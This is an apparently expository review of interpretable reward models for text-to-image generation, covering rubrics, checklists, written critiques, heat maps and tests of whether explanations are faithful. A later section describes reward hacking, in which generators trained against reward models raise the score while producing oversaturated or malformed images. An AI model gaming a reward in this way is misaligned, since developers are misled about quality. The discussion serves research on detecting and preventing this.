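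| Qwen3-VL-8B with rubrics from Pick-a-Pic | 62.4% | 61.5% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing two images directly | 70.8% | 65.6% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with rubrics from HPDv3 | 70.8% | 70.0% | 69.0% |

The third row counts a tie as half a correct answer. This is the fair way to measure the improvement on MMRB2, which is from 58.0% to 62.5%. Kao and colleagues emphasize a different figure for the unaided judge, 26.5%, which counts every tie as a mistake and makes the improvement look much larger. Together, the two figures for the unaided judge imply that it gave both images the same score on 63% of the pairs and ranked another 10.5% wrongly. When it did separate two images, it was right about 72% of the time. The unaided judge mainly lacks a scale fine enough to separate close images, and a weighted sum of up to 20 probabilities supplies one.

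On the same benchmark, the rubrics beat HPSv3 by 3.1 points, but with 1,000 pairs, chance could account for much of that gap. HPSv3 also uses an older network, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B matches HPSv3 even when it chooses between two images directly, with no rubrics or preference data.

On HPDv3's own test set, however, the 8B judge with rubrics scores 63.9%, 10 points below HPSv3's 74.0%. HPSv3 has the advantage of training on many pairs from the same source, but that advantage is useful to a developer who wants to predict that population's choices. Using Gemini as the judge narrows the gap to 4 points but makes the reward less open, since nobody outside Google can inspect the network that answers the questions.

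Two figures in the Pick-a-Pic comparison may be swapped. Kao and colleagues report 63.8% for PickScore on that test set, about the same as their own method, and 70.5% for HPSv2. But 70.5% is exactly what Kirstain and colleagues reported for PickScore, which, unlike HPSv2, was trained on Pick-a-Pic. If the figures are swapped, Kao and colleagues' method, which uses readable criteria, scores about 7 points below PickScore on this test set rather than less than one point below.

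The figures of 1.6 points for VisionReward and 10 for the 8B judge with rubrics come from different test sets and different networks, so comparing them is only a rough guide. The difference is consistent with the training data behind each method. Xu and colleagues used millions of labels to train a network on their particular questions, while Kao and colleagues use 256 preference pairs and a judge with no such training.

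Kao and colleagues say that they use less than 0.01% of the annotated preference data, but 256 of HPDv3's 1.17 million comparisons is about 0.02%. More importantly, they chose the 256 with the help of an existing reward model, which they don't name. Reward models of this kind normally learn from large numbers of human comparisons, so the method probably depends on the sort of dataset it is meant to replace. The selection could also affect the rubrics. If the existing model overvalues attractive faces, it will score two images far apart when they differ in attractiveness, and the sample will contain too many such pairs.

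Learning the rubrics takes only two to four hours on four GPUs, but applying them requires the judge to examine each image up to 20 times, once for each rule. Kao and colleagues estimate that this takes about 21 times as much computation per image as a reward model like HPSv3. The extra computation is manageable for a few thousand images, but scoring 40,000 images during reinforcement learning would require up to 800,000 calls to the judge.

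### What the learned rubrics reveal

Kao and colleagues print their final lists of rules with the weights. The list that the 8B judge uses after learning from HPDv3 has 19 rules and can be read in a few minutes. The heaviest rule, at 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting. Under the sixth, at 0.76, the judge should put composition and atmosphere ahead of "literal semantic accuracy, such as text fidelity or object counts" when doing so makes the picture look much better.

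That rule explicitly allows a beautiful picture of three apples to beat a plain picture of four. With a scalar reward, discovering this preference would take an experiment. Here, a developer who disagrees with the rule can remove it from the list and recompute every score without retraining anything. Kao and colleagues likewise argue that visible weights make biases easier to find and correct, and their own list supports this claim.

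The same list also shows that a weighted set of sentences can be hard to interpret. The seventeenth rule forbids leaving out requested objects to make a scene attractive, which nearly contradicts the sixth, and its weight is only 0.02. Three rules describe sharp, high-resolution pictures in slightly different words, and their weights of 1.05, 0.84 and 0.39 add up to 2.28. Technical quality may well affect this reward more than lighting does, although lighting is at the top of the list.

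A rule with a large weight can still have little effect on the scores. The highest weight that the 32B version of the judge learned from Pick-a-Pic, 1.84, is for a rule about the texture of well-known objects, such as the brushed steel of a DeLorean. The second highest, 1.70, is for a rule about glass sculptures. Each rule probably came from one or two of the 256 pairs. The judge is instructed to answer "yes" when a rule mentions something that the prompt doesn't. In the apples example, both pictures would therefore get a probability near 1 on the glass sculpture rule, and the rule would cancel out. To learn what drives the scores, an auditor needs to know how much the answers to each rule vary between images, but the published lists give only the weights.

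The lists also change with the judge. On HPDv3, lighting ranks first for the 8B judge, while detailed textures rank first for the 32B judge, at 2.03. Some difference is expected, because the two judges make different mistakes and Gemini writes new rules in response to them. Each list is therefore a set of rules that predicts the HPDv3 annotators' choices when used with a particular judge, not a description of what the annotators care about.

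The way Kao and colleagues remove negative weights can also distort the weights that remain. As they describe the procedure, they fit all the rules together, discard those with negative weights, and keep the other weights unchanged. The two equivalent rules with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 have a combined effect of 0.2. Dropping the second leaves the first at 0.5, two and a half times what the data support. The sparsity penalty makes such pairs rarer but doesn't rule them out. VisionReward's procedure avoids the distortion because it continues fitting after setting the negative weights to zero.

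### Where the answers come from

Both rewards meet the standard for a traceable score. A faithful explanation would also require each answer to depend on what its question asks about, and each answer comes from a large network that is no easier to inspect than HPSv3. When the judge gives 0.9 to "the number of objects matches the prompt" for a picture of four apples, it may have counted them, or it may give a high probability to any tidy picture of apples.

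VisionReward's human labels make it possible to check the model's individual answers as well as its total score. Xu and colleagues compared the answers with human labels on 1,209 images, and accuracy ranged from 99.7% on whether an image is empty to 26% on one question about hands. Across broader groups of questions, the model was right 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 62% to 73% for GPT-4o. Some of the individual figures still overstate the model's ability. On another question, whether hands are perfect, it was right 90% of the time, which it could achieve by nearly always answering no if perfect hands are rare. The question with the largest weight, whether the image matches the prompt, has no accuracy figure.

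No person labelled whether images satisfy AutoRubric-T2I's rules, so the only evidence that the judge applies them correctly is that the weighted total predicts votes better than chance. The total could do that even if many of the judge's answers reflected general attractiveness rather than the rules. Some rules would be hard for a person to label too. The sixth applies when a picture's aesthetic quality is "significantly higher", but the judge sees one image at a time and has nothing to compare it with.

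Separate answers make it more informative to test a reward by editing the picture. If an auditor paints in a fourth apple, a scalar reward shows only that the total rose, perhaps because the extra apple improved the composition. With rubrics, the answer on number should rise while the answer on lighting stays the same, and any other result would show which rule isn't working. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kao and colleagues report such a test.

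## Checklists, critiques and marked regions for each image

VisionReward and AutoRubric-T2I use the same questions for every image. A general question such as "does the number of objects match the prompt?" leaves the judge to work out which objects matter and how many there should be. Other methods explain individual cases with a checklist for one prompt, a written critique of one image or pair, or a map of the flawed regions in an image.

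### Questions taken from the prompt

*TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turns each prompt into a set of questions about the image. The language model GPT-3, given 15 worked examples, lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" produces the yes/no question "are there three dogs?" and the multiple-choice question "how many dogs are there?". A second language model then answers every question from the prompt alone, and the method drops the questions on which the two models disagree. People checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found only 7 unreasonable.

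A visual question-answering model, which answers questions about pictures, then takes the exam by looking at the generated image. The score is the share of questions it gets right. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings of how well images matched their prompts, compared with 0.33 for the plain CLIP similarity. (Papers on checklists call this match "faithfulness", which is a different matter from a faithful explanation.)

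*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that many such questions were badly formed. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" covers two facts, so a "no" doesn't show whether the motorcycle is missing or has the wrong colour. Other questions repeat each other, which counts one fact twice. Question-answering models also give contradictory answers, such as "no" to "Is there a motorcycle?" and "yes" to "Is the motorcycle blue?"

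One method has a language model break the prompt into the smallest statements that can be true or false, turn each into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on others. If the answer to a question is no, the method skips every question that depends on it. Experts who examined the questions for 30 prompts judged that 96.5% asked about a single fact, compared with 78.5% for TIFA, and that 97.5% were free of duplication, compared with 65.4%. Some questions still could not be answered by looking at the image. For a prompt about giraffes "in their enclosure", the method included a check on whether the giraffes owned the enclosure.

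### Two red apples on a blue plate

Ban and colleagues use the same kind of question tree as a reward. For the prompt "two red apples on a blue plate", the tree could have six questions. Suppose the generator draws two red apples on a blue tablecloth, with no plate. The table compares a judge that answers every question with one that follows the tree.

| Question | Depends on | Every question asked | Tree followed |
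|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there apples? | – | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Are there exactly two apples? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Are the apples red? | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Is there a plate? | – | No | No |
| 5. Is the plate blue? | 4 | Yes | Skipped, counts as no |
| 6. Are the apples on the plate? | 1 and 4 | No | Skipped, counts as no |
| Score | | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The judge that answers every question has given the picture credit for a blue plate because there is a lot of blue under the apples. Skipping question 5 prevents this. Write $y_q$ for the result of question $q$, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The rule sets $y_q = 0$ whenever any question that $q$ depends on has a 0, and otherwise takes the judge's answer. The reward is the average over the whole set of questions $Q$:

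$$s(x, c) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} y_q$$

The tree also acts as a set of weights. An image without the plate loses three of the six points, while one with three apples instead of two loses only one and scores 0.83. An image with nine apples would also score 0.83. These weights depend on how many details the prompt happens to mention about each object, whereas the weights on VisionReward's fixed questions come from people's choices.

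Ban and colleagues consider the extra penalty for a missing object an advantage. They tested this by training one generator with the skipping rule and one without it. The generator trained without the rule won 45.8% of their comparisons. With 1,000 prompts, that shortfall from 50% is slightly larger than chance would explain. Replacing the tree with 15 general questions for all prompts led to a 3.4-point drop, which is close to the margin of error.

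A checklist of requested things can't detect unrequested ones. If a dog sits next to the apples, all six answers stay the same. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* therefore adds a second checklist of what should be absent, with about 26,000 questions for 10,000 prompts. It covers explicit prohibitions and implied ones, such as clutter in a picture meant to be minimalist.

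### How reliable the answers are

A language model writes the questions, and a vision-language model answers them. Ban and colleagues use Gemini 3 Pro to write the questions and Qwen3.5-27B to answer them. They compared answers from Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 3 Flash with one person's labels for 1,810 questions about 100 images. Qwen3.5-27B matched the labels 91.9% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash matched them 93.0% of the time.

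These figures overstate how well the judges detect faults, because the correct answer was "yes" for 72% of the questions that had a definite answer. A correct answer of "no" indicates a fault, and on those questions Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B were right only 81% to 85% of the time. An older judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, was right on 49% of them, so it missed about half of the faults, even though its overall accuracy was only about five points lower. Since every question is phrased so that "yes" is the desired answer, a judge that tends to agree will give high scores. TIFA's multiple-choice questions are less vulnerable to this, because a judge can't answer a question like "how many dogs are there?" by agreeing.

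The skipping rule removes some false "yes" answers but multiplies the effect of a false "no". Ban and colleagues show this, perhaps unintentionally, with 33 questions about an image of the god Vishnu under a peepal tree. When Gemini 3 Flash was given all the questions at once, it answered that there was no peepal tree, so three questions about leaves, sunlight and bark were lost too. When given the questions one at a time, it found the tree, its green leaves and the sunlight. One of the 10,000 training prompts has a question on which 52 others depend.

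The tree doesn't catch every contradiction either. When asked one question at a time about the same image, Gemini answered "no" to whether Vishnu had exactly eight arms but "yes" to whether he had four on the left and four on the right.

The choice of question writer matters as well. Ban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new checklists for the 310 difficult prompts of their benchmark and scored 11 commercial generators again. The generators' average scores fell by 0.05 to 0.09, but their order hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of averages. For a single prompt, however, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.67. Ban and colleagues attribute this to noise that averages out over many prompts. A leaderboard can rely on that averaging, but group-based reinforcement learning compares images for one prompt at a time, where the choice of question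 writer makes a real difference. (The description of this test gives Gemini's checklists about 10 questions each, while the benchmark's statistics give an average of 31.)

*RubricRL* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of ten criteria per prompt, with no dependencies between them. o4-mini writes several sets of criteria, with the suggested topics in a different order each time, and then selects the ten most important. It is told to use six or seven of the ten for how well the image matches the prompt and the rest for visual quality. The same model then grades each image on each criterion as 1 (pass) or 0 (fail), and the reward is the unweighted average. Feng and colleagues describe the weighting as adapting to the prompt, but only the selection of criteria adapts, since all ten count equally.

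Ten annotators checked 1,000 of these criteria. They found that 98.1% were consistent with the prompt and 0.95% contained invented requirements, and they agreed with o4-mini's grades 94.8% of the time. At that accuracy, all ten grades would be right for about 59% of images if errors were independent. With 18 questions and Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy of 91.9%, all the answers would be right for about 22%. Errors probably cluster on difficult images, so the true shares of fully correct checklists should be higher, but a long checklist is still likely to contain a wrong answer.

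A readable criterion can have different effects depending on the network that applies it. Feng and colleagues used several graders to train a generator based on the language model Phi-3. Its counting accuracy on GenEval was 45.6% before training, 61.3% after training with o4-mini as the grader, and 45.6% after training with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. An auditor would have found object counts among the criteria in each case, but they had no measurable effect on counting with the Qwen2.5 grader.

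Even o4-mini didn't count well enough to train every generator. A weaker generator scored 24.7% after training with it, compared with 25.0% before. Feng and colleagues explain that o4-mini miscounts when objects are tangled together, such as overlapping zebras or intertwined bicycles, and that this happens more often in poor images. Its grades are therefore least reliable for the generators that most need correction.

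A checklist gives developers a score they can trace to individual items, which are more useful than the parts of a general rubric. For one long portrait prompt, Ban and colleagues can list about 17 failures among 74 requirements, including a missing lip ring and the wrong tattoo text. But Ban and colleagues instruct the judge not to explain its yes-or-no answers, and Feng and colleagues allow only a 1 or 0. A reader can recompute a score of 3/6 but cannot tell why the judge failed to find a plate.

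### Critiques written before the score

A vision-language model can write a critique giving its reasons before it scores an image. Such models produce text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it, so a critique can influence the score only if it comes first. Even then, the critique may not faithfully explain the score, because the model still has access to the image and may rely on that instead.

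Training a model to write critiques requires examples, but preference datasets record choices without reasons, so developers have used models to generate the reasons. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues built UnifiedReward-Think in three stages. They first had GPT-4o write reasoning for a small set of image pairs and trained their model to imitate the format of that reasoning. The model then wrote its own reasoning for a much larger set of labelled pairs, and they trained it further on the cases where its verdict matched the human choice. Finally, they used the cases it got wrong for reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts.

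This procedure checks the verdict but not the reasons for it. With two images to choose from, a critique that leads to an arbitrary verdict matches the label half the time. If a person preferred a picture of three apples for its evening light, and the model's critique selects the same picture because of a fourth apple that isn't there, the filter keeps that critique as a good example.

*RationalRewards* (2026) states the underlying idea in terms of probability. It treats the reasons as a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observed but that would explain the data. Let $x$ stand for the prompt and the two images, $z$ for a critique and $y$ for the choice. The probability of the choice is then a sum over all the critiques the model might write:

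$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Suppose only two critiques of the apple pictures are possible, and the model writes each half the time when it isn't given the human label. It picks the picture of three apples 90% of the time after writing "the evening light is beautiful" and 20% of the time after "one apple is missing". Its overall probability of picking that picture is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If the human label shows that the person chose that picture, the probability that the light was the reason rises from 50% to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%.

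Real critiques are too numerous to add up, so variational methods of this kind maximize a lower bound instead. In its usual form, with $q(z \mid x, y)$ for a model that proposes critiques when it already knows the choice, the bound is

$$\log P(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log P(y \mid x, z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, y)\,\Vert\, P(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term favours critiques that make the recorded choice likely. The second penalizes critiques that the model would be unlikely to write without knowing the choice. Neither term depends on what the person was thinking. If "the light is beautiful" and "the wood looks realistic" make the recorded choice equally likely, preference data can't distinguish them, and the model will write whichever its earlier training made more likely.

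*RationalRewards* reports that its 8-billion-parameter model predicts preferences about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and nearly as well as GPT-5, with 10 to 20 times less training data than scalar reward models need. Written reasoning may account for much of that reduction, but the starting network also matters, as HPSv3 and DiT-Reward showed. Separating the two effects would require training the same network on the same pairs with and without critiques.

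In some training data, the score is assigned before the critique that explains it is written. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a template for giving a language model an edited image with a quality score from 1 to 4 and having it write a critique that justifies the score. For a score of 2, the suggested faults include a distorted face, blurred edges and inconsistent shadows. For a score of 4, the critique is supposed to mention perfect lighting and the absence of artifacts. The language model has to defend the score convincingly even if it is wrong. A model trained on these critiques therefore learns what people would expect to read next to a given score.

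A critique is unfaithful if it misstates why the person chose an image or why the model assigned its score. Accuracy on held-out preferences does not directly measure either error.

### Criteria for one person

A critique that uses the same criteria for everyone will misdescribe what people with unusual tastes prefer. Two systems published in 2025 instead infer each person's criteria from their earlier choices.

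*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, a reward model that adapts its criteria to each user. One network takes a few image pairs the user has already judged and generates possible reasons for each preference. A second network uses these reasons to choose criteria for a new pair, scores both images on each criterion, and adds up the scores. It might choose realism and calm colours for one user, and drama and contrast for another.

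To train the first network, Lee and colleagues asked it to explain each correct choice and then the opposite one, and used the two texts as a preference pair. This presumably makes the explanations sharper, but because the same network can argue for either image on request, a plausible explanation proves little. For the second network, GPT-4o wrote the examples, and Lee and colleagues discarded those that picked the wrong image, used fewer than three criteria or added up the scores incorrectly.

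They also built a test set, PIGBench, from 75 people's rankings of images for deliberately vague prompts. They report that PIGReward is more accurate than existing methods there and on three other datasets, but some of the baseline figures are hard to believe. On Pick-a-Pic pairs without ties, they report an accuracy of 54.3% for PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues measured at 70.5%, and 6.7% for HPSv2. The HPSv2 figure is so far below chance that it must come from an unusual way of counting or an error, and either would make PIGReward's lead uncertain.

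*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's taste with five elements: art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. These were chosen most often when 100 people picked the most important elements from a list of 15. PreferThinker first predicts what the user likes and dislikes in each element, then scores two images against that profile.

Real users rarely state their tastes in this form, so Xu and colleagues simulated 80,000 users, giving each one a random profile and generating images to match. Claude 3.7 then wrote the reasoning for these cases with access to both the profile and the correct answer. Filtering left 60,000 examples.

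With simulated users, researchers can check whether the model found the true reason for each preference, because the profile determined the images from the start. During reinforcement learning, PreferThinker is rewarded for predicting a profile close to the true one as well as for reaching the correct verdict. But a real person may prefer a picture because it resembles their childhood home, which no combination of the five elements would capture.

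A taste profile is probably the most useful explanation here for the person whose images are being scored, because they can say whether a description like "prefers muted colours" is true of them. They couldn't do that with a list of weights fitted to many people's preferences. However, the profile doesn't let them tell whether muted colours affected the score.

### Marking the place

A critique that mentions "distorted hands" doesn't show where they are in the image. In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Liang and colleagues asked people to mark where generated images looked implausible or failed to match the prompt. The annotators also marked the words of the prompt that the image left out or misrepresented, and rated each image for plausibility, match with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality. A network trained on the resulting dataset of about 18,000 images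 predicts the ratings, the marked words and two heat maps, which show how likely a person would be to mark each part of the image.

Implausible regions are easier to locate than mismatches with the prompt, and the predicted maps matched people's marks more closely for implausibility. A hand with six fingers has a definite location, but when a plate is missing, one annotator might mark the table under the apples, another the apples and a third nothing. Marking the word "plate" in the prompt avoids this problem and, much like a checklist, connects the fault to the request.

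Liang and colleagues used the predictions to improve image generation. They selected good training images by their predicted scores, and they used the heat maps as masks so that a generator repainted only the marked regions. The marks are useful for repainting even if they play no part in the scores. A user can also look at a marked hand and decide whether it needs repair.

A heat map is weaker as an explanation of the score. The network predicts the map and the ratings from shared internal features, but through separate output layers. It doesn't use the map to compute the plausibility rating, so erasing the map would leave the rating unchanged. The two may agree only because both are trained to match the same annotators' judgments.

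ImageDoctor, which Guo and colleagues introduced in *ImageDoctor: Diagnosing Text-to-Image Generation via Grounded Image Reasoning* (2025), ties the location of flaws more closely to the score. It locates possible flaws, writes out its reasoning about them, and then scores the same four qualities, so the locations and reasoning could influence the scores. ImageDoctor also produces heat maps, which Guo and colleagues use as a dense reward, one that varies across the image. A heat map can direct the correction at a malformed hand, whereas a single score gives the whole image the same advantage, so training discourages a well-drawn face along with the hand.

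When the map is used this way, it becomes part of the reward. A developer who looks at it sees the signal that reached the generator, but not why the network marked that region. *RationalRewards* also proposes using its critiques to locate faults and derive dense rewards.

### Tests of a faithful explanation

Written critiques need two tests, one of whether the critique depends on the picture and one of whether the score depends on the critique. If the prompt asks for four apples and the picture shows three, painting in the fourth should remove the complaint "one apple is missing" from the critique. For the second test, one can keep the original picture, replace the complaint with "all four apples are present", and let the model continue to the score. If the score doesn't change, the sentence didn't affect it. If the score rises, the sentence did affect it even though it was false, so the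 first test is still needed to check that the critique depends on the picture.

Wang, Li and colleagues report a related result for UnifiedReward-Think. After learning to reason in writing, the model also judged images better when it had to answer directly, without written reasoning. So it can reach good verdicts without the critique. This makes it risky to assume that a written critique contains the reasoning behind the verdict, though it doesn't prove that the model ignores the critiques it writes.

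*Walk the Talk?* (2025) presents a way to measure this over many cases for language models that answer questions. The method changes one concept in a question at a time, records how much the answer changes, and compares these effects with how often the model's explanations cite each concept. Faithful explanations often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite those with small ones. Applied to a reward model, the test might show that adding a missing object raises the score by 0.05 on average and that brightening the scene raises it by 0.40. If the critiques mention missing objects 90% of the time and lighting 20% of the time, they are unfaithful even if every sentence in them is true.

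One can test whether the score depends on a marked region by repairing the region and scoring the picture again. Because repainting can change texture and sharpness as well as the fault, one should also repaint an unmarked region of the same size as a control and compare the two changes in score. If repairing a marked hand raises the score by 0.30 and repainting a patch of wall raises it by 0.02, the score depends on the hand. If both raise it by 0.30, the increase probably comes from the repainted texture. Liang and colleagues repaired marked regions to get better pictures, but this test would also require the change in score and the control.

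Checklists allow a more precise version of this test. For the apples on the blue tablecloth, painting a white plate under them should change the answers to questions 4 and 6 to "yes" and leave question 5 at "no", raising the score from 3/6 to 5/6. If question 5 also changed to "yes", the judge would be taking the colour from the cloth, a mistake that the skipping rule had hidden while there was no plate.

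The human checks by Ban, Feng and their colleagues compare a judge's answers with people's. This shows how often the answers are true, but not what in the picture produced them. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which explains why a reward model scored one written answer above another, includes a test with a similar limit. A language model that doesn't see the reward model's scores grades each explanation on whether it describes real differences between the two answers and gets their direction right. Given the two apple pictures, "this one has more apples" and "this one has warmer light" could both get full marks, even if only one of these differences affected the reward.

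Different tests of the same explanation can also produce conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such conflicts to three choices in a test's design: what to compare the original input with, how to measure the model's response, and how to combine the results. If the marked region is a hand, an auditor could replace it with a well-drawn hand, blur it or cover it with a grey square. A grey square would probably lower the score even if the hand was the worst part of the picture, so an auditor who used one could reject a correct mark. Auditors should therefore choose the comparison before seeing the results.

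Faithfulness tests can themselves be tested. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) edits language models so that the true reason for an answer is known, then measures how often a faithfulness test ranks the true explanation above a false one. An image version could use a reward that depends only on brightness. A sound test should then reject any critique that attributes the score to something else, such as the number of apples.

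Tests that edit the picture don't need the model's weights, but replacing a sentence in the middle of a critique requires control over the model's partial output. This is easy with an open-weight model such as Qwen3.5-27B. With a commercial judge such as o4-mini, an outside auditor can do it only if the provider's interface allows it.

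## What happens when a generator is trained against the reward

A reward model's accuracy on a test set measures how well it ranks existing images. When a generator is trained against the model, it produces new images, and training favours those that the model overrates. This can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises while the images get worse by the standard the score is meant to represent.

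### Why a test set misses these errors

Suppose that one in a hundred of a generator's pictures contains garbled lettering, and that the reward model scores these pictures 2 points too high. If the test set pairs the generator's pictures at random, about 2% of the pairs have lettering in exactly one picture. Even if the model ranks all of these pairs wrongly, its accuracy falls by at most 2 percentage points, a difference that would be hard to notice among published reward models.

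Training a generator against the reward can make garbled lettering far more common if the reward model overrates it. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ on moving away from the original generator, the ideal result of training multiplies each picture's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the picture's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose pictures with garbled lettering get 2 undeserved points and all pictures otherwise score the same. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of garbled lettering are multiplied by $e^4 \approx 55$, and its share of pictures rises from 1% to about 36%. With $\beta = 0.25$, the share rises to about 97%. The reward model's test accuracy stays the same throughout.

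During training, a generator can also produce pictures unlike any that people voted on. The preference data doesn't determine how the reward model scores these pictures.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, offer two further explanations. One is that prompts differ in the highest score a good picture can reach. They generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that the range of scores varied from prompt to prompt. If the best picture for a prompt scores 0.7 without exploiting the reward model, and training keeps pushing the score towards 1, only exploits can raise it further. They blame the common loss $C - \sum_k w_k R_k$, which uses one target $C$ for every prompt. But $C$ is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The more likely problem is that this loss keeps falling as the scores rise, so training never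 stops pushing them up.

Their other explanation is that reward models that predict human preferences poorly are easier to exploit. They count CLIP (60.3% accuracy) and HPS (72.9%) as weak, and ICT (87.6%) and HP (88.5%) as strong. ICT and one of the two datasets used to measure these accuracies come from their earlier work, so the ranking is not independent evidence.

In one experiment, researchers trained a generator on CLIP's score alone and tracked the other scores. After 200 steps, CLIP's score had risen by 3.4%, while HPS and HP had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP's score was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%. A developer who checked the other scores only at step 200 would have missed these larger declines.

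### The faults that different rewards produce

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, against different rewards and compared the damage each caused. They used HPSv2 to predict human preference, the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether the requested objects were present, and ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, to judge how well the image matched the prompt. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps.

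| Reward | What improved | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Its own score and a separate aesthetic score | Oversaturated colours, unrealistic pictures, objects in the wrong places |
| Grounding DINO | Its own score | Simple scenes built around the objects, lower aesthetic and preference scores |
| ORM | Its own score | Much the same as with Grounding DINO |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together | Both scores, more moderately | Still oversaturated and unrealistic |

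With HPSv2, the measurements began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Grounding DINO is the most transparent of these rewards because a person can check which objects it found, but training against it also made the pictures worse. A detector doesn't reward a convincing background, so the generator isn't trained to keep one.

All four settings also produced structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such a fault. With ties counted as half, ImageReward ranked the fault-free picture higher 68% of the time, Grounding DINO 58%, ORM 56% and HPSv2 53%, which is no better than guessing. Grounding DINO and ORM gave both pictures the same score in about 70% of pairs, because they still count a malformed object, such as a bent racket, as that object.

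Their remedy is an extra reward, ArtifactReward, which needs only about 200 labelled pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers a written question about whether the picture contains unrealistic faults. The reward is the probability the model assigns to "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" has a probability of 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the picture scores 0.75.

Most of the effort goes into wording the question. A language model is given examples that the current wording gets wrong, suggests what is missing and rewrites the question. The procedure keeps the versions that best separate the labelled pictures. One final version lists irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction for the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

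ArtifactReward scored the picture without flaws higher in 80% of the 202 pairs. The main text doesn't state whether these pairs were separate from the pictures used to tune the question, so the figure may be too high. Its effect on training is better evidence. The table shows results for two sizes of Janus-Pro on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures.

| Generator and reward | Consistency with the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
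|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, untrained | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B, untrained | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

The larger generator's results fit the definition of reward hacking, since training on HPSv2 made its pictures more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt. The smaller generator improved on all three measures, so GPT-4o's ratings don't support the claim that its pictures got worse overall, even if many had visible faults. ArtifactReward raised realism for both generators and lowered aesthetic ratings, a drop that Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colour.

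### A scalar reward against written rules

Kao and colleagues made the most direct comparison between scalar and readable rewards. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO and varied only the reward, which was HPSv3, PickScore, or a set of rubrics applied by Qwen3-VL-8B. The rubrics were either AutoRubric-T2I's weighted ones or AutoRule's simpler, equally weighted ones. The benchmarks UniGenBench++ and TIIF measure how well images follow prompts, using short and long versions of each prompt.

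| Reward | UniGenBench++, short | UniGenBench++, long | TIIF, short | TIIF, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule, from HPDv3 | 62.1 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPDv3 | 62.7 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| AutoRule, from Pick-a-Pic | 62.0 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
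| AutoRubric-T2I, from Pick-a-Pic | 62.4 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

Training against HPSv3 made the generator worse on UniGenBench++ but better on TIIF, so it didn't damage prompt following in general. On the short UniGenBench++ prompts, the score for following a requested style fell from 87.6 to 81.2, and the grammar score fell from 62.3 to 53.2. The drop in style would be expected if a scalar reward pulls every picture towards the same popular look. With the learned rubrics, the style score rose to 90.0, but the grammar score still fell, to 58.6.

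The learned rubrics beat the simpler ones in all four columns for both datasets, though sometimes by very little. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, the generator trained with AutoRubric-T2I's rules from HPDv3 scored 3.9 points higher than the one trained with HPSv3. AutoRule accounts for 3.3 of those points, and learning and weighting the rules added only 0.6. On TIIF's short prompts, learning and weighting added 2.5 points.

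Even AutoRule's share may come from a newer judge rather than from the rules, because both sets of rubrics rely on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is newer than the network HPSv3 was built from. Training against Qwen3-VL-8B's own overall score, without any rubrics, would show how much the newer judge contributes, but Kao and colleagues don't report such a run.

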